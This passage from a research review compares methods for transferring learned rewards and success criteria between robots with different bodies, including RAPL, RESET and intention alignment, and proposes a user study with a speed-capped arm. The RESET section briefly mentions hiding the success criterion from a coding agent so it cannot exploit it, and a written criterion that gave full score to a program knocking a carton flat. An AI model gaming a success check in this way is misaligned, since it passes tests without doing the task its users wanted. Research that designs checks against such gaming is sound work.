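The Kuka learned the task about as well with RAPL's reward as with the true one, while the other methods hardly ever succeeded. The reward from direct reward learning depended on the robot arm in the image, while RAPL's mostly did not. Leaving out the arm is useful when the new robot looks different, but the task of pushing objects across a table didn't need speed or strength that only one of the arms had.

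RAPL's reward is computed from one image at a time. A cup carried along the same path at half the speed produces the same images, so a slow arm's pace can't become part of the reward. The reward also can't represent a person's wish for a slow pace.

The only experiment with rankings from real people used a single Franka arm. With 20 rankings per task, the share of attempts that the user judged good rose from 0.2 to 0.8 for picking up a cup, from 0.2 to 0.5 for placing a fork and from 0.4 to 0.7 for picking up a bag of crisps. Each figure comes from 15 attempts.

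### Goals and success criteria

A robot can also inherit a test for whether the task is finished, and work out for itself how to pass it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RESET*, do this with a single real demonstration per task:

1. A language-model agent rebuilds the scene in a simulator from the demonstration's first image and depth measurements.
2. The system turns the final state into a success criterion. For example, the apple has to be in the bowl, with the gripper no longer holding it, and it has to be still. A person confirms each criterion once.
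3. The system replays the recorded movements in the rebuilt scene. If the simulated gripper misses a grasp that the real one made, or the outlines of the objects don't match, the scene is probably wrong.
4. A coding agent, Claude Opus 5.5, writes a control program and tries it on practice layouts. It reads where the program failed and revises it. The program can't see the criterion, so it can't exploit it.
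5. Other robots receive the same scene and criterion, and repeat the fourth step with their own bodies.

The source robot was xTrainer, which has two six-jointed arms with simple grippers. The three target robots received no demonstrations. The researchers first ran xTrainer's final programs on each target without practice, to see whether copying the code would be enough. The table covers eight tasks, such as stacking cups, opening a drawer and sweeping.

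| Robot | Body | xTrainer's code, simulated | After its own practice, simulated | After its own practice, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xTrainer | Two six-jointed arms | – | 97% | 73 of 80 |
| Dual-arm Franka | Two seven-jointed arms | 94–100% on five tasks, 0–24% on three | 96% | 76 of 80 |
| ARX LIFT2 | Six-jointed arms on a lift, with less reach | No task succeeded | 80% | 61 of 80 |
| Unitree G1 | Humanoid with five-fingered hands | 18% on one task, none on the others | 77% | 13 of 40 |

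The criterion and the scene carried over to all three robots, but the code did not. In the final programs, 94.5% of the Franka's functions were identical to another robot's, while the G1's agent wrote 86.7% of its functions from scratch. LIFT2 shared 78.2% of its functions with another robot but could not use any xTrainer program unchanged, so the few functions that depend on the body determined whether a program worked. For two of the tasks, the researchers also gave LIFT2 and the G1 only the scene and the criterion, without xTrainer's plan or notes. The robots succeeded 74% to 94% of the time, about as often as with the notes.

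Inferring the criterion from a demonstration worked better than writing it in words. In a task that involved lifting a carton onto a box, the written criterion "carton on box" gave a full score to a program that knocked the carton flat. The criterion inferred from the demonstration required the carton to be upright, so the same program scored zero.

The real G1's poor results are another example of what happens when a model leaves out a limit. In simulation, where the researchers fixed its lower body, the G1 succeeded in 84% of attempts at the four tasks it later tried for real. The real robot succeeded in 33%. Its base shifts whenever its arms move, and the programs had never been trained with this movement.

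RESET reveals little about preferences for how a robot does a task. The criterion covers only the final arrangement of objects, so a robot could carry coffee over a laptop at full speed and pass. The researchers also discarded simulated layouts in which an object was out of reach, so the tests didn't cover what a robot should do when it can't achieve the goal, which is the difficulty with the plates and the top shelf. Sun and colleagues mention X-Sim, a 2025 method that derives a reward from how objects move in simulation. Such a reward could capture how a task is done, but the demonstrator's limits also affect how objects move.

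In *Cross-Robot Behavior Adaptation through Intention Alignment*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) have robots adapt to a demonstrator's intention instead of its movements. They tested this with seven different real robots working together on multi-step tasks in 30 scenarios. Their method also divides work within a team according to what each robot can do, so a step one robot can't do could go to another. Earlier methods usually needed the robots to have similar physical abilities, according to Washington University in St. Louis (*Robots learn by imitating other robots*, 2026). The university describes robots learning the intentions of other robots, which is a different problem from learning what a person prefers.

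### Did the new robots have new abilities?

To test whether inferred preferences still hold for a robot with different abilities, an experiment needs two robots, one of which can do something useful that the other can't. It also needs a person whose preferences the designer doesn't already know.

| Transfer | What changed in ability | Who decided what was good |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus to Atlas | The new robot has to balance | The operator, by demonstration |
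| Ant to an Ant with two legs disabled | The new robot lost two legs | The experimenters |
| Half Cheetah with one working leg to two | The new robot gained a leg | The simulator's running reward |
| Short stick to longer stick | The new robot can keep objects together | A reward function written by the experimenters |
| Franka to Kuka | Little that matters for the task | A reward function written by the experimenters |
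| xTrainer to three other robots | Reach, hands and balance | A demonstration, with a criterion that a person confirmed |

In the two experiments where the new robot clearly gained an ability, the ability let it earn more of the same reward. A Half Cheetah with two working legs runs faster, and the simulator's reward always increases with speed. The experiments therefore didn't require working out whether the old robot was slow because it couldn't run faster or because a person wanted it to run slowly.

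### An experiment that would settle more

None of these experiments infers a real person's preferences with an explicit model of one robot's limits and then asks the same person to judge a robot with other limits. The slow-arm example suggests how one could work:

1. The experimenters use a single arm and cap its speed in software. Removing the cap gives them a faster arm that looks the same, so only its ability changes.
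2. Participants guide the capped arm past a seated person three times, in whatever way they like. Nobody shows them a correct path.
3. Two learners receive the same demonstrations. One leaves the quick wide pass out of the choice set, because the capped arm can't do it. The other includes it by mistake.
4. The experimenters remove the cap and let participants try the faster arm, so that they know what it can do.
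5. Each learner asks one question, "quick and wide, or slow and wide?", and then chooses a motion for the faster arm.
6. Participants watch both choices in random order, without knowing which learner made them, and say which they prefer. They also demonstrate their own preferred motion on the faster arm, as a check.

The question in the fifth step is essential. Suppose half the participants dislike waiting and value clearance (reward 1), the other half like slow motion (reward 2), and everyone demonstrates the slow wide pass. A learner that accounts for the robot's limit then gives the two rewards equal probability, so if it has to guess, it will suit half the participants. A learner that ignores the limit always chooses the slow pass, which also suits half of them, so without the question the experiment would find no difference between the correct model and the wrong one.

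With one question and β = 1, the learner that accounts for the limit follows the answer and picks the right motion for 73% of people. The other learner is 93% confident beforehand that the person wants a slow pass, and an answer of "quick" lowers this only to 83%. It therefore chooses the slow pass whatever the answer, and is right for only 50% of people.

Even this difference would be hard to detect in a small group. The two learners choose different motions only for the half of the participants who answer "quick". If those people also vote with β = 1, about 61% of them will vote for the motion from the learner that knows about the limit. The experimenters would need about 340 participants, each voting once, to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. They would need fewer if each person voted several times. Several of the user studies with real robot arms had ten or twelve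 participants.

The experimenters should also add an arm that looks different but has the same speed cap, to check that people aren't reacting to its appearance. Half the participants could start with the faster arm and then judge the capped one. That would test whether the robot can find a person's second choice when it can't perform their favourite motion.
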